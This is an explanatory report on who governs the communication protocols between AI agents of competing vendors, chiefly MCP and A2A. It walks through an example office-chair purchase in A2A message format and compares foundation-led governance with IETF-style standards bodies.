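# Who governs the communication protocols between AI agents of competing vendors

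## How agents of different companies talk to each other, and what there is to govern

Agent communication protocols are agreed rules for the form, order and meaning of the messages that AI agents from different makers use to find one another, hand over work and return results. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task through several steps on someone's behalf, such as comparing suppliers, placing an order and then chasing a late delivery. Email also relies on shared protocols. A customer of one email company can write to a customer of another because both companies' servers follow the same rules, and neither company has to ask the other's permission first.

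The two most important protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google announced A2A in April 2025 to connect one agent to another. Since August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has hosted both.

### Why vendors want a shared format at all

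Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, writes that before A2A, engineers had to write custom code for every pairing of one company's agent with another's. Connecting n vendors this way takes n(n − 1)/2 links, so 20 vendors need 190 links and 100 vendors need 4,950. If all the vendors adopt one protocol, each builds a single connection to it, which reduces the totals to 20 and 100. A new vendor joining the original 20 would then build one connection instead of 20. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, warn of the same quadratic growth among the agents themselves once each exchanges messages with all the others.

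Twenty is the best case, though. It holds only if every vendor uses the same version and reads the rules in the same way, and if the rules cover enough of the job. Researchers had agent languages, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, long before today's AI models. These two gave each message a verb such as "request" or "inform" and set rules for the conversation that followed. Du and colleagues find that these languages expressed meaning well but lacked internet-wide addressing, verifiable identity and governance, and that they largely stayed in research prototypes.

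The arithmetic also explains why a successful format is worth controlling. A network effect exists when each new user makes a product more valuable to the others. A vendor picks the protocol its partners already use, which gives the next vendor more reason to pick it. A format that becomes common this way, without any formal decision, is a de facto standard. MCP can reasonably be called one. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries. (Downloads include automated installations, so they measure developers' reliance on MCP, not the number of agents.) A drawback of the same process is lock-in, in which users stay with a format because leaving it would be more trouble than a better one would be worth.

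A2A's position is less settled. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, while Rijo reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it. The two figures are compatible, because endorsing a protocol takes much less work than building products on it.

### Tools, agents, discovery, identity, payment

A purchase through agents involves several kinds of message, and different groups write the rules for each. MCP connects an agent to tools such as a database, a calendar or a calculator. A2A connects an agent to other agents, which may ask questions, take days to do the job or refuse it. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the split with a car repair shop. The mechanic agent uses MCP to run the diagnostic scanner and raise the lifting platform, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock.

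Discovery is how an agent learns that another agent exists. A2A covers some of it by specifying how an agent's owner describes the agent and a default place to publish the description. There is no standard interface for a registry, a searchable directory of agents, and other groups have started working on this. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) reports on one such effort, Agentic Resource Discovery, written by people from Microsoft, Google and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

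Identity is proof of who is at the other end. A2A has no identity system of its own and relies on the ordinary web's login and encryption methods, so somebody can still control who gets access even though the message format is open. On Google's own hosting service, for example, a caller needs a Google Cloud authorisation for every A2A operation, from sending a message to cancelling a task, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. Finally, payment has its own protocols, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe.

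There are many protocols, and their names are confusing. Branscombe lists three separate protocols with the initials ACP, one of which, IBM's, merged into A2A in August 2025. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described the situation to Branscombe as a "land grab". The layers also overlap in practice. Rijo notes that IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards group, has reference agents for buying and selling advertising that use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries. So the people who govern MCP also govern some of the trade between companies, though MCP was originally meant to connect an application to its tools.

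### Forty office chairs

Suppose an architecture firm needs 40 office chairs by mid-January. Its purchasing agent runs on one AI vendor's software, and the furniture dealer's sales agent runs on a rival's. The two businesses have never dealt with each other. Microsoft (2026) advertises that a developer can take an agent that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service and open it to outside partners through A2A with a few lines of code. The firm and the dealer are fictitious, but their messages follow the format of A2A 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026.

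In A2A's terms, the purchasing agent is the client and the sales agent is the server, or remote agent. The client first fetches the dealer's Agent Card, a machine-readable description of the sales agent, from a fixed path on the dealer's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. In this short card, an ellipsis replaces the web address.

```json
{
  "name": "Alder Seating Sales Agent",
  "description": "Quotes and sells office chairs to businesses.",
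  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "...", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "buyerLogin": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "order-chairs",
    "name": "Chair orders",
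    "description": "Checks stock, quotes a price and takes orders.",
    "tags": ["furniture", "orders"]
  }]
}
```

The entries under `supportedInterfaces` list where the client can send messages and which technical variant and version of A2A to use. Those under `securitySchemes` describe how a caller can prove its identity, and `skills` lists the jobs the agent offers to do. All of this is the dealer's own description of its agent. Ghumare compares the example requests that a skill may contain to "product copy". The dealer may add a digital signature, which a client can use to check who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the agent does its job well.

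The purchasing agent has now found a suitable skill. It logs in and sends its request.

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "We need 40 office chairs with adjustable arms by 15 January. Our limit is 9,000 euros."
    }]
  }
}
```

The role value shows that the message comes from the client's side, whether or not a person typed it. The sales agent could reply directly, which is enough for a simple question. For an order, it opens a task, A2A's unit of work, with an ID and a state. The task starts as `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED` and moves to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`.

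At this point MCP enters. The sales agent has to look up stock and prices in the dealer's own systems, so it calls a tool:

```text
POST /stock HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: check_stock
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "check_stock",
            "arguments": {"item": "chair-adjustable", "quantity": 40}}}
```

A complete request also carries the identity and capabilities of the calling program. The method and the tool's name stand in the headers, outside the main body, so that the dealer's network equipment can direct or block the call without opening the rest. The stock database returns its figures to the sales agent, and the purchasing agent sees nothing of the lookup. It sees only the next A2A response:

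```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-481",
    "contextId": "ctx-77",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-2",
        "taskId": "task-481",
        "contextId": "ctx-77",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{
          "text": "40 in black: 210 euros each, 8,400 in total. Only 25 in grey. Which colour, and do you accept the price?"
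        }]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The state `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` pauses the task until the client replies. The purchasing agent answers under the same task number:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-3",
    "taskId": "task-481",
    "contextId": "ctx-77",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "Black. We accept 8,400 euros."}]
  }
}
```

The dealer may want a payment authorisation before it reserves the chairs, in which case the task pauses again, in the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. If the purchasing agent is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up the chain until the request reaches someone with the power to approve it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends sending the credential through a separate secure channel, because a credential inside the messages could pass through every agent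 in the chain. Once the dealer has its authorisation, the task ends with a result, which A2A calls an artifact.

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-481",
    "contextId": "ctx-77",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "order-1",
      "name": "Order confirmation",
      "parts": [{
        "data": {"item": "chair-adjustable-black", "quantity": 40,
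                 "total": 8400, "currency": "EUR",
                 "delivery": "2027-01-14"},
        "mediaType": "application/json"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

A task ends in one of four states (completed, failed, cancelled or rejected) and then accepts no further messages. If six chairs arrive with broken arms, the purchasing agent has to open a new task for the complaint, where it can cite the old task's number.

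A2A specifies the message envelope, the task number and the state, but has no field for a price, a quantity or an acceptance. In these messages, the offer and the "we accept" are free text, and the dealer chose the labels in the order confirmation. Two agents can therefore follow A2A correctly and still disagree about whether 8,400 euros includes tax.

### What stays hidden

The exchange deliberately leaves out how the sales agent arrived at 210 euros. One of A2A's guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents work together using what they declare and exchange, without sharing their internal reasoning, plans or tools. In Ghumare's summary, a client gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

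Companies have good reasons to want this. The dealer is unlikely to want to show its pricing rules to every caller, and it can replace its AI model next month without telling customers. But the architecture firm cannot tell from the messages whether another buyer paid 190 euros, or whether the shortage of grey chairs was real. It is also hard to see who authorized a purchase, because the dealer's server checks the calling program's login, but the core message has no dedicated field for the person who approved the spending or the limit that person set. The two sides can agree to add these details. Whether they do, and in whose format, is a question of who governs the protocol, and it affects whether an audit record could later settle a dispute.

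### The powers that make up control

Control over a protocol consists of at least six powers that different organisations can hold, although people often call a protocol "open" or "controlled" as if this were one property.

The most obvious power is the power to edit the protocol's text. In A2A, a single file is the authoritative definition of every message's format, and developers must regenerate the software libraries from it, so whoever can approve a change to that file can change what every compliant agent sends. Such changes cost other people money. Version 1.0 of A2A renamed the task states and changed how a message identifies its contents, and programs written for the older format could not read the new one without a compatibility mode. MCP's July 2026 release removed the opening handshake and session numbers, on which some developers had built. It also introduced a rule requiring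 at least twelve months' notice before the project removes a feature, which limits the editors' power a little.

A protocol's editors usually work within a standards body or an open-source foundation. A standards body, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) or the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), has a formal procedure for writing and approving technical standards. An open-source foundation, such as the Linux Foundation, is a non-profit that holds a project's trademarks and legal assets and gives it rules and funding. But the project's maintainers generally decide what goes into the protocol's text.

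Approving extensions is a separate power. An extension adds something that the core protocol lacks, such as a standard field for a spending limit. Anyone may define one for A2A, and an agent's owner may mark it as required in the Agent Card. A client that does not support a required extension gets an error and no service. This is harmless when a small dealer does it, but a marketplace through which half of an industry sells could use a required extension to set rules for the whole trade without changing the core protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on the July release describe a formal process for moving an MCP extension from experimental to official, and the people who grant official status decide whose extension becomes the norm.

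The A2A project publishes its libraries under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code but gives no right to the project's trademarks. A company that dislikes the editors' decisions can start a rival version, but it may not be able to call it A2A. A rival version under an unknown name starts without the network effect.

The registry may prove the most valuable of the six. Our architecture firm's agent knew where to look for the dealer's card, but an agent that starts with only "find me chairs" needs a directory. Du and colleagues point out that such a directory resembles a search engine more than a telephone book, since it has to rank many agents that all claim to do the job. Branscombe concludes that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find easily, or at all. This power does not depend on the message format, so a company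 could give away an entire protocol and still decide which dealer comes first.

Whoever writes a protocol's reference code, the official libraries that developers build on, has a less visible influence over how it is used, because many developers will work from the library and never read the specification. Ghumare describes how the official server software for A2A version 0.3 tolerated agents that mixed quick replies with task updates in one stream, and developers came to rely on this. In version 1.0 the software enforced the rule against mixing them, and those developers' agents began to fail while running. Developers also depend on when the libraries are released. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of the same guide, records that the JavaScript library reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the text of the standard was final. Until then, JavaScript developers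 had no finished official library for the new version.

The last thing to govern is the certification of conformance. A conformance test checks whether a product follows the written standard. The A2A Project publishes a compatibility kit and a validation tool that developers can use to test their own agents. Certification goes further because someone awards a badge and can withhold it. If large buyers deal only with certified agents, the certifier decides who can trade with them.

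### Five views on who should hold these powers

Supporters of vendor-led open-source foundations want the protocols to stay where most of them are now, with the engineers who build the products, under a neutral non-profit's rules. Supporters of the formal internet standards bodies want the protocols' core text to go through the slower public procedures that produced the web's basic protocols. A third camp wants to build something for agents similar to the utility that banks jointly own and use to send payment messages, which central banks supervise. Others think public authorities should steer the choice of protocol, or mandate one, because private bodies are not accountable to the people affected by agents' dealings. A fifth camp opposes all of these proposals and argues that no one should pick a winner yet, since vendors can compete on protocols and software can translate between them.

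## The case for vendor-led open-source foundations

Companies that build agents wrote both MCP and A2A. Supporters of this arrangement think these companies should keep writing the protocols, as long as they work in public and a neutral foundation holds the name and the legal assets. The vendors' engineers are the first to find out when a message format fails. A format is also of little use until the large vendors adopt it in their products, and they are more likely to adopt one they helped write. Most of the people who make this case work for those vendors or for the foundation, so it is worth comparing their claims about neutrality with the rules they have adopted.

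### How the protocols came to the Linux Foundation

MCP began as an internal Anthropic project. In the launch announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), or AAIF, Anthropic's Mike Krieger recalled that the company's own teams had needed it, and that Anthropic open-sourced it in November 2024 hoping other developers would find it useful. MCP had no formal governance for its first eight months. At the end of July 2025, the project introduced formal governance (Model Context Protocol, 2025), including a system of written change proposals inspired by the programming languages Python and Rust.

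Google gave up A2A much sooner, announcing the protocol in April 2025 and donating it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists six other companies that would help form the new project: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow.

IBM launched a competing protocol, ACP, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in March 2025. In August, IBM merged it into A2A. Blair and Segal (2025), who work for IBM and Google, write in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that they immediately noticed how similar the two teams' approaches were. IBM now has a seat on A2A's steering committee alongside the seven founding companies. The merger is probably the best single example for supporters of foundations, because IBM gave up its own protocol for one started by a competitor, Google, two months after Google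 gave up sole ownership of it. The timing doesn't prove that the transfer persuaded IBM, but merging would have been much riskier for IBM while Google could still change A2A alone.

Cisco's AGNTCY project moved to the Linux Foundation in July 2025. Cisco and several smaller companies, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, had backed it to help agents find each other, prove their identities and exchange messages. It works with both A2A and MCP but partly overlaps with A2A. The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY* predicted that the foundation would keep both projects and leave developers to resolve the overlap. A foundation of this kind hosts protocols, but the people who work on them decide whether they merge.

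On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation announced the AAIF to host agent software separately. It started with three projects: MCP; goose, the payments company Block's program for running agents; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project. A2A stayed in the Linux Foundation's general portfolio until the AAIF took it over in August 2026.

By then the AAIF had more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at its launch, according to the foundation's figures in Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*. The launch figure looks too low, because the founding announcement lists 49 members. A starting count of 49 also matches the February 2026 total, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members and a total of 146. With either launch figure, membership grew at least fivefold in eight months.

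### Speed, working code and a shared name

MCP's early growth is the main evidence that vendor-led foundations move quickly. Within about a year of its release, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data through the protocol, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. At the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Stephen O'Grady of the research firm RedMonk estimated that MCP took 13 weeks to become a household name, presumably among developers, compared with about 13 months for Docker, a popular tool for packaging software. But most of this happened while MCP still belonged to Anthropic, so although it shows how fast a vendor's engineers can move, it is weak evidence of how fast they move inside a foundation.

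As evidence, supporters can point to MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display a form or a chart inside a conversation with an AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from OpenAI's software and a community project, and released it on 26 January 2026. David Nalley, an AWS director who chairs the foundation's board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the move to neutral governance made this collaboration possible. The release came seven weeks after the foundation's launch, which is quick for two competitors to agree on a standard, so much of the work had probably begun before the launch.

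Supporters also want working code to come before the final text. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a prototype that reviewers can run before a change to the protocol is accepted. If the change affects how programs behave, someone must also write a test that covers every "must" and "should" in the proposal, or explain any omissions, and a sample implementation must pass that test before the change becomes final. These requirements are meant to catch ambiguities early, because two engineers can easily read the same paragraph differently and not notice until their programs fail to connect. The safeguard is incomplete, though, because a change can become final before the official libraries support it.

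The licences let a small company build on either protocol without paying or asking anyone. MCP's contributors keep the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone under Apache 2.0, so no single owner can later put the whole protocol under worse terms.

The MCP trademark protects users from Anthropic, the protocol's founder, as well as from imitators. MCP is legally part of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company whose policies cover the use of the project's name, so even Anthropic would have to use a different name if it split from the other vendors and started its own version.

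These protections matter because they make competitors willing to invest. In *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A's 150 or so partners include direct competitors, and argues that such a group stays together only if no participant controls the protocol. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach less importance to how many members there are than to how early the vendors set up neutral governance. Companies need a dependable way to number versions, test products and approve changes, and this is easier to agree on before each has built its business around a different format. This argument can be judged on its merits, even though seven of the paper's eight authors work at Microsoft, which has a seat on the AAIF's board.

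### What a board seat costs, and what it buys

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has a Governing Board, which handles strategy, budget and membership policy, and a Technical Committee, which reviews projects proposed for admission. The published price of a Platinum membership, which guarantees a seat on the board, is $350,000, or $370,000 for a company that doesn't yet belong to the Linux Foundation. Eight companies hold all eight Platinum memberships, so no other company could buy one today.

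Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat, which went to Zhong Wu of Shopify in January 2026. The foundation's announcements up to May 2026 list 40 Gold members in total. At list prices, they would pay $8 million, almost three times the Platinum members' $2.8 million, but they have far fewer seats. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their number of employees, on top of their Linux Foundation dues. They can join working groups and propose people for committees, but are not guaranteed a board seat.

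Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the Technical Committee, which meets every two weeks in sessions that anyone can watch. According to a copy of the Agentic AI Foundation's project rules, a new project needs votes from a majority of all committee members, or five of the eight, and then the board's approval. The foundation used to admit only projects that companies already used widely and that had a diverse group of maintainers. In September, Surtani (2026), the foundation's technology chief, announced an easier first stage for young projects because the old test had kept out software that the field needed.

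Money therefore buys influence over the foundation's budget and which projects it hosts, but it doesn't directly buy a vote on the text of MCP or A2A, since each protocol has its own group that approves changes.

### How a change gets into MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a hierarchy of maintainers. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as a software library, and core maintainers above them steer the protocol's text. Two lead maintainers at the top can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The project's governance document calls the lead maintainers "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title that other open-source projects also use.

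Suppose the architecture firm that ordered 40 chairs wants MCP to include a standard field for a spending limit, so that a dealer's ordering tool can reject any purchase above 9,000 euros. The firm's developer would have to go through these steps:

1. The developer takes the idea to the working group that covers the subject, or proposes a new group if none exists.
2. The working group agrees to sponsor a written proposal. If no group does so within 180 days, the project closes the file, although the developer can revive it later by finding a sponsor.
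3. The developer builds a prototype.
4. The core maintainers discuss the proposal at one of their meetings, which take place every two weeks. They look at the prototype, the benefit to other users, the support in the community and the fit with the project's plans. They can accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments.
5. After acceptance, the developer adds the exact wording, a complete sample implementation and the test. The sponsor checks everything, and the change becomes final.

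The guidelines advise trying an idea as an extension first where possible. An extension goes through the same review twice, once to reach a trial stage and once to become stable.

The official documents don't state how large a majority the core maintainers need to accept a proposal. A copy of the Model Context Protocol guidelines on an unofficial website describes a recorded seven-day vote in which more than half of all core maintainers, including the two leads, must vote in favour, which currently means five of eight people.

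### How a change gets into A2A

Companies hold the votes in A2A. As of March 2026, A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* listed eight companies that each appoint one employee to a Technical Steering Committee and can replace that person at any time. Developers are supposed to discuss significant changes publicly on GitHub. The committee seeks consensus and votes only if it has to.

When it does vote, half the members must be present, and a majority of those present decides. Four people are enough for a meeting, so three companies can decide a question about a protocol that 150 organisations support. A vote by email needs five.

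The architecture firm could publish its spending-limit field as an A2A extension without asking the committee. To become official, the extension would need at least one production-ready implementation, proper documentation, signs that others want it and people committed to maintaining it. A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* then requires a committee vote under the same quorum.

The company seats are meant to be temporary. The governance text describes the present arrangement as a "startup phase", after which the committee is supposed to adopt a permanent one, perhaps with elections. The change is due in December 2026, 18 months after the project began, though the committee may pick another date.

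### Who holds the seats now

The table counts seats by employer. The names for MCP come from the project's list in early December 2026, and the employers come from announcements between January and April. The board column shows the eight founding Platinum members and the Gold members' representative. The A2A column shows the committee as of March.

| Employer | AAIF Governing Board | MCP lead and core maintainers | A2A steering committee |
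|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 4, including both leads | 0 |
| AWS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Shopify | 1, for the Gold members | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow | 0 | 0 | 1 each |

Fourteen companies hold all 25 seats, and AWS, Google and Microsoft have one in every column. The difference between MCP and A2A comes from MCP's rule that seats belong to individuals, who keep them when they change jobs. The project's stated reasons for this rule include preventing "capture by any single organization". But because the seats don't formally belong to companies, no rule limits how many one company's employees can hold. A2A's cruder system gives Google one vote in eight.

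### The objection that the founders are still in charge

Critics can argue that Anthropic gave up the Model Context Protocol (MCP) name but still employs the people who decide what goes into the protocol. The project's rules on roles describe the lead maintainer's post as a lifetime appointment for founders. When one lead leaves, any remaining lead chooses the successor. The two leads are David Soria Parra, who works at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, who had moved there from Microsoft before the project announced his promotion in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

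Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance structure. Even if the maintainers from Google, Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI all wanted to abolish the leads' veto, they could not put the question to a vote. Soria Parra said at the April roundtable that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance since it joined the foundation. He meant to reassure people that MCP was still a bottom-up project, but a critic could cite the remark as evidence that the leads had kept their control.

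The foundation replies that a company can no longer change a protocol to suit its own products. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the project as "protected from single-vendor constraints". MCP's rules also contain some protections. Its maintainers must put the project's interests above their employer's, and the core maintainers should consider whether their group represents the whole range of MCP's users. Two-thirds of the core maintainers, and then LF Projects, must approve any amendment, so Anthropic's four people cannot rewrite the rules by themselves. Two-thirds is six of eight if the leads count as members of the group.

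This answer works well for A2A, where Google needs other companies' votes to do anything, but only partly for MCP. MCP's leads can appoint core maintainers directly and remove those they disagree with, so the other maintainers' votes offer limited protection in a serious conflict. Commercial pressure offers better protection. If Anthropic forced through a change that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI disliked, they could refuse to build it into their products, and MCP would lose much of its value to Anthropic as well. This threat works against a harmful addition but is much weaker against a veto, because the other companies cannot use a blocked feature unless they agree on an extension or start a rival version.

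The critics' second complaint is that a foundation can be neutral among vendors without being neutral between vendors and everyone else. Nalley writes that the foundation should keep these technologies from developing under "the proprietary control of a few companies". The open licence means the technologies aren't proprietary, but a few companies still control them. The Agentic AI Foundation counts 1,289 contributors to A2A from 262 organisations, and eight of those organisations vote. Supporters would reply that somebody has to make the final decision, and that the companies with the most engineers working on the protocol are a sensible choice.

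### Regulators, users and small firms

Regulators have no formal role in approving changes to either protocol. A government body can join the AAIF as an Associate member for free, as can universities and non-profits. It can then take part in community work and propose new working groups, but it has no vote and no board representation. In May 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reported 12 new Associate members and mentioned national laboratories and government agencies among the institutions that had joined.

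The AAIF also has working groups on "identity and trust", "observability and traceability" and "governance, risk and regulatory alignment". These are the natural places to discuss whether a message should record who approved a purchase, but the groups can only make proposals to the board and the Technical Committee. A regulator that wants such a record in every A2A message must persuade the vendors' engineers or use its legal powers outside the foundation.

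Small firms are better placed to take part. A company with fewer than 100 employees can become a Silver member for $10,000, including its Linux Foundation dues, and its developers can contribute to the protocols even if it doesn't join. In principle, one of them could even become a core maintainer of MCP. The normal route takes at least 14 months: two or three as an active contributor, six as a recognised member of the project and six as a maintainer. An architecture firm probably can't pay an engineer to work on MCP for that long, as AWS can. The eight people who now decide on MCP's text all work for one of five very large companies.

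Ordinary users have the least say. Soria Parra said at the roundtable that the foundation had brought the maintainers more direct input from business users, which gives large customers a way to complain about a bad design. People whose personal agents book flights or buy groceries have no comparable representative. They can open an issue on GitHub, but they would first have to know that their agent uses MCP.

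## The case for formal internet standards bodies

The architecture firm has no realistic way to vote on MCP or A2A, but its staff could join the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) today by subscribing to a mailing list. The IETF writes many of the standards for carrying data across the internet. It has no paying members or company seats, and everyone takes part as an individual, though employers usually pay for their time. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web, including the language that controls how pages look, and its member organisations pay dues.

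The IETF already governs part of the chair purchase. The firm's agent fetched the dealer's Agent Card over HTTP, an IETF standard, from a `/.well-known/` address, an IETF convention. The `Bearer` login in the card comes from OAuth, the IETF's standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf. Supporters of the standards bodies want more of the communication between agents to be standardised in the same way. In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), Cullen Jennings of Cisco argues that a standards organisation brings together the views of many people and vendors, and that the result usually spreads much further than one vendor's work.

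### Objections, patents and outside reviewers

A company gains no formal advantage by sending more employees to an IETF working group, because the group doesn't decide by counting votes. Its chairs must judge whether the group has dealt with each technical objection. Anyone who thinks they judged badly can appeal, first to the chairs and then to three higher bodies in turn. The drafts, emails and meeting minutes are public. In A2A, by contrast, eight companies vote when the developers disagree.

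Before the IETF approves any standard, volunteers who had no part in writing it review its security, and a security director can hold it up until the authors fix any weaknesses. This review matters for agents because one agent often hands its permissions to the next, and a mistake in that step could let a stranger's agent spend a firm's money.

According to the opening slides in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), anyone who knows that their own or their employer's patents cover a contribution must disclose this or stay out of the discussion. This makes it harder for a company to surprise others with a patent after they have built products on the standard, but a company that discloses a patent can still charge for it. W3C generally requires working group members to give free licences to any patents that the standard needs. The Apache 2.0 licence, which MCP's contributors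 use, also grants users a licence to the patents that a contribution needs. On patents alone, then, a vendor-led foundation may protect a small firm better than the IETF does.

### From exploratory meeting to published standard

A proposal takes the following route through the IETF:

1. Someone publishes an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months. Nobody has to approve it, so a draft with the IETF's name on it carries no endorsement.
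2. The authors look for support, often at informal side meetings, and then request a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF. This is an exploratory meeting that anyone can attend. Some BoFs only share information. Others are meant to lead to a working group, and Wood (2026), in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, writes that these have to show enough consensus, enough energy and a tight enough scope.
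3. The supporters write a charter, which lists what the group will produce and what it will leave alone. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, asks for public comments and decides whether to approve it.
4. The working group revises its drafts, mostly by email, until the chairs judge that it has reached rough consensus.
5. The whole IETF gets at least two weeks to comment. Reviewers from other areas read the text, and any area director can block it until the authors resolve a specific problem.
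6. The text appears as a numbered document called an RFC, with the status of Proposed Standard. It can become a full Internet Standard later, once at least two independently written programs work together and many people use them.

It is easy to tell when a group has been formally created, because the steering group, the IESG, announces it. *WG Action* (2025), for example, announced on 23 October the creation of Web Bot Auth, a group working on how automated programs prove their identity to websites.

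Supporters' best precedent is QUIC, a faster way to carry web traffic that Google designed for its own browser and servers. Google began using it in 2013, and the IETF formed a working group on it in 2016. The group replaced Google's own encryption with standard internet encryption and changed much else, and competing browsers adopted the result. If A2A followed this route, it would keep its existing users and no longer depend on eight companies' votes. But the QUIC standard came out in May 2021, more than four years after the group started, while A2A took 11 months to go from announcement to version 1.0.

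### Rough consensus and running code

The IETF's unofficial motto comes from a talk that David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, gave in 1992. The IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting", he told its members, and believed in "rough consensus and running code". (MCP's "Benevolent Dictator for Life" would presumably count as a king.)

Rough consensus means that a group has answered every serious objection, though some people may still dislike the answer. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, an RFC from 2014, Pete Resnick argues that five people for a proposal and a hundred against could still amount to rough consensus if the hundred, perhaps recruited by a company, had no unanswered technical objection. One person who has found a real flaw can also stop a proposal that everyone else likes. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an idea to learn where people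 disagree without producing a number that they could mistake for a vote.

The "running code" in the IETF's motto means that engineers trust a design more when programs already use it. However, the IETF usually doesn't require a working program for a Proposed Standard. MCP's written rule requiring a prototype is stricter.

### TCP/IP against OSI

The method's reputation rests largely on a contest in the 1980s and early 1990s over how computers should connect. A small group of researchers funded by the US Defense Department developed TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols. Its rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began in 1977 and developed with the telephone-standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

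OSI had far more official support than TCP/IP. Governments in Europe and North America favoured it, and from 1990 the US government required federal agencies to ask for it when they bought network equipment. But national delegations and large companies had settled many of their disagreements by putting both sides' preferences into the standard as options. OSI's transport layer alone came in five classes, so two products could both follow OSI and still fail to connect. Meanwhile, universities could get a working version of TCP/IP at little cost as part of a popular version of the Unix operating system. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

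Supporters of the IETF take this as proof that open argument among engineers, tested by working programs, beats a committee of official delegates. The dates support only part of that claim, because researchers designed TCP/IP in the 1970s, before the IETF first met in 1986.

The IETF took over maintenance of TCP/IP when the design already worked, much as the Linux Foundation did with MCP. Military funding and free software also helped TCP/IP win, whatever the merits of the IETF's rough-consensus process.

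The history also offers little support for having a standards body design a new agent protocol from scratch. MCP and A2A have running code today, and a new IETF protocol without users could lose out as OSI did. The history offers more support for the QUIC route, in which the IETF takes a protocol that already works and opens up its further development. Parts of OSI did survive, including X.509, an ITU standard for the certificates that prove a website's identity. The dealer's website relies on such a certificate whenever an agent connects to it securely.

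### Shenzhen, March 2026

By early 2026 the IETF had more agent proposals than its participants could follow. In November 2025, Jennings and Jonathan Rosenberg, a co-author of the main standard for internet phone calls, held a side meeting in Montreal that drew 125 people in the room and about as many online. Other groups also held side meetings, which often clashed with the official programme.

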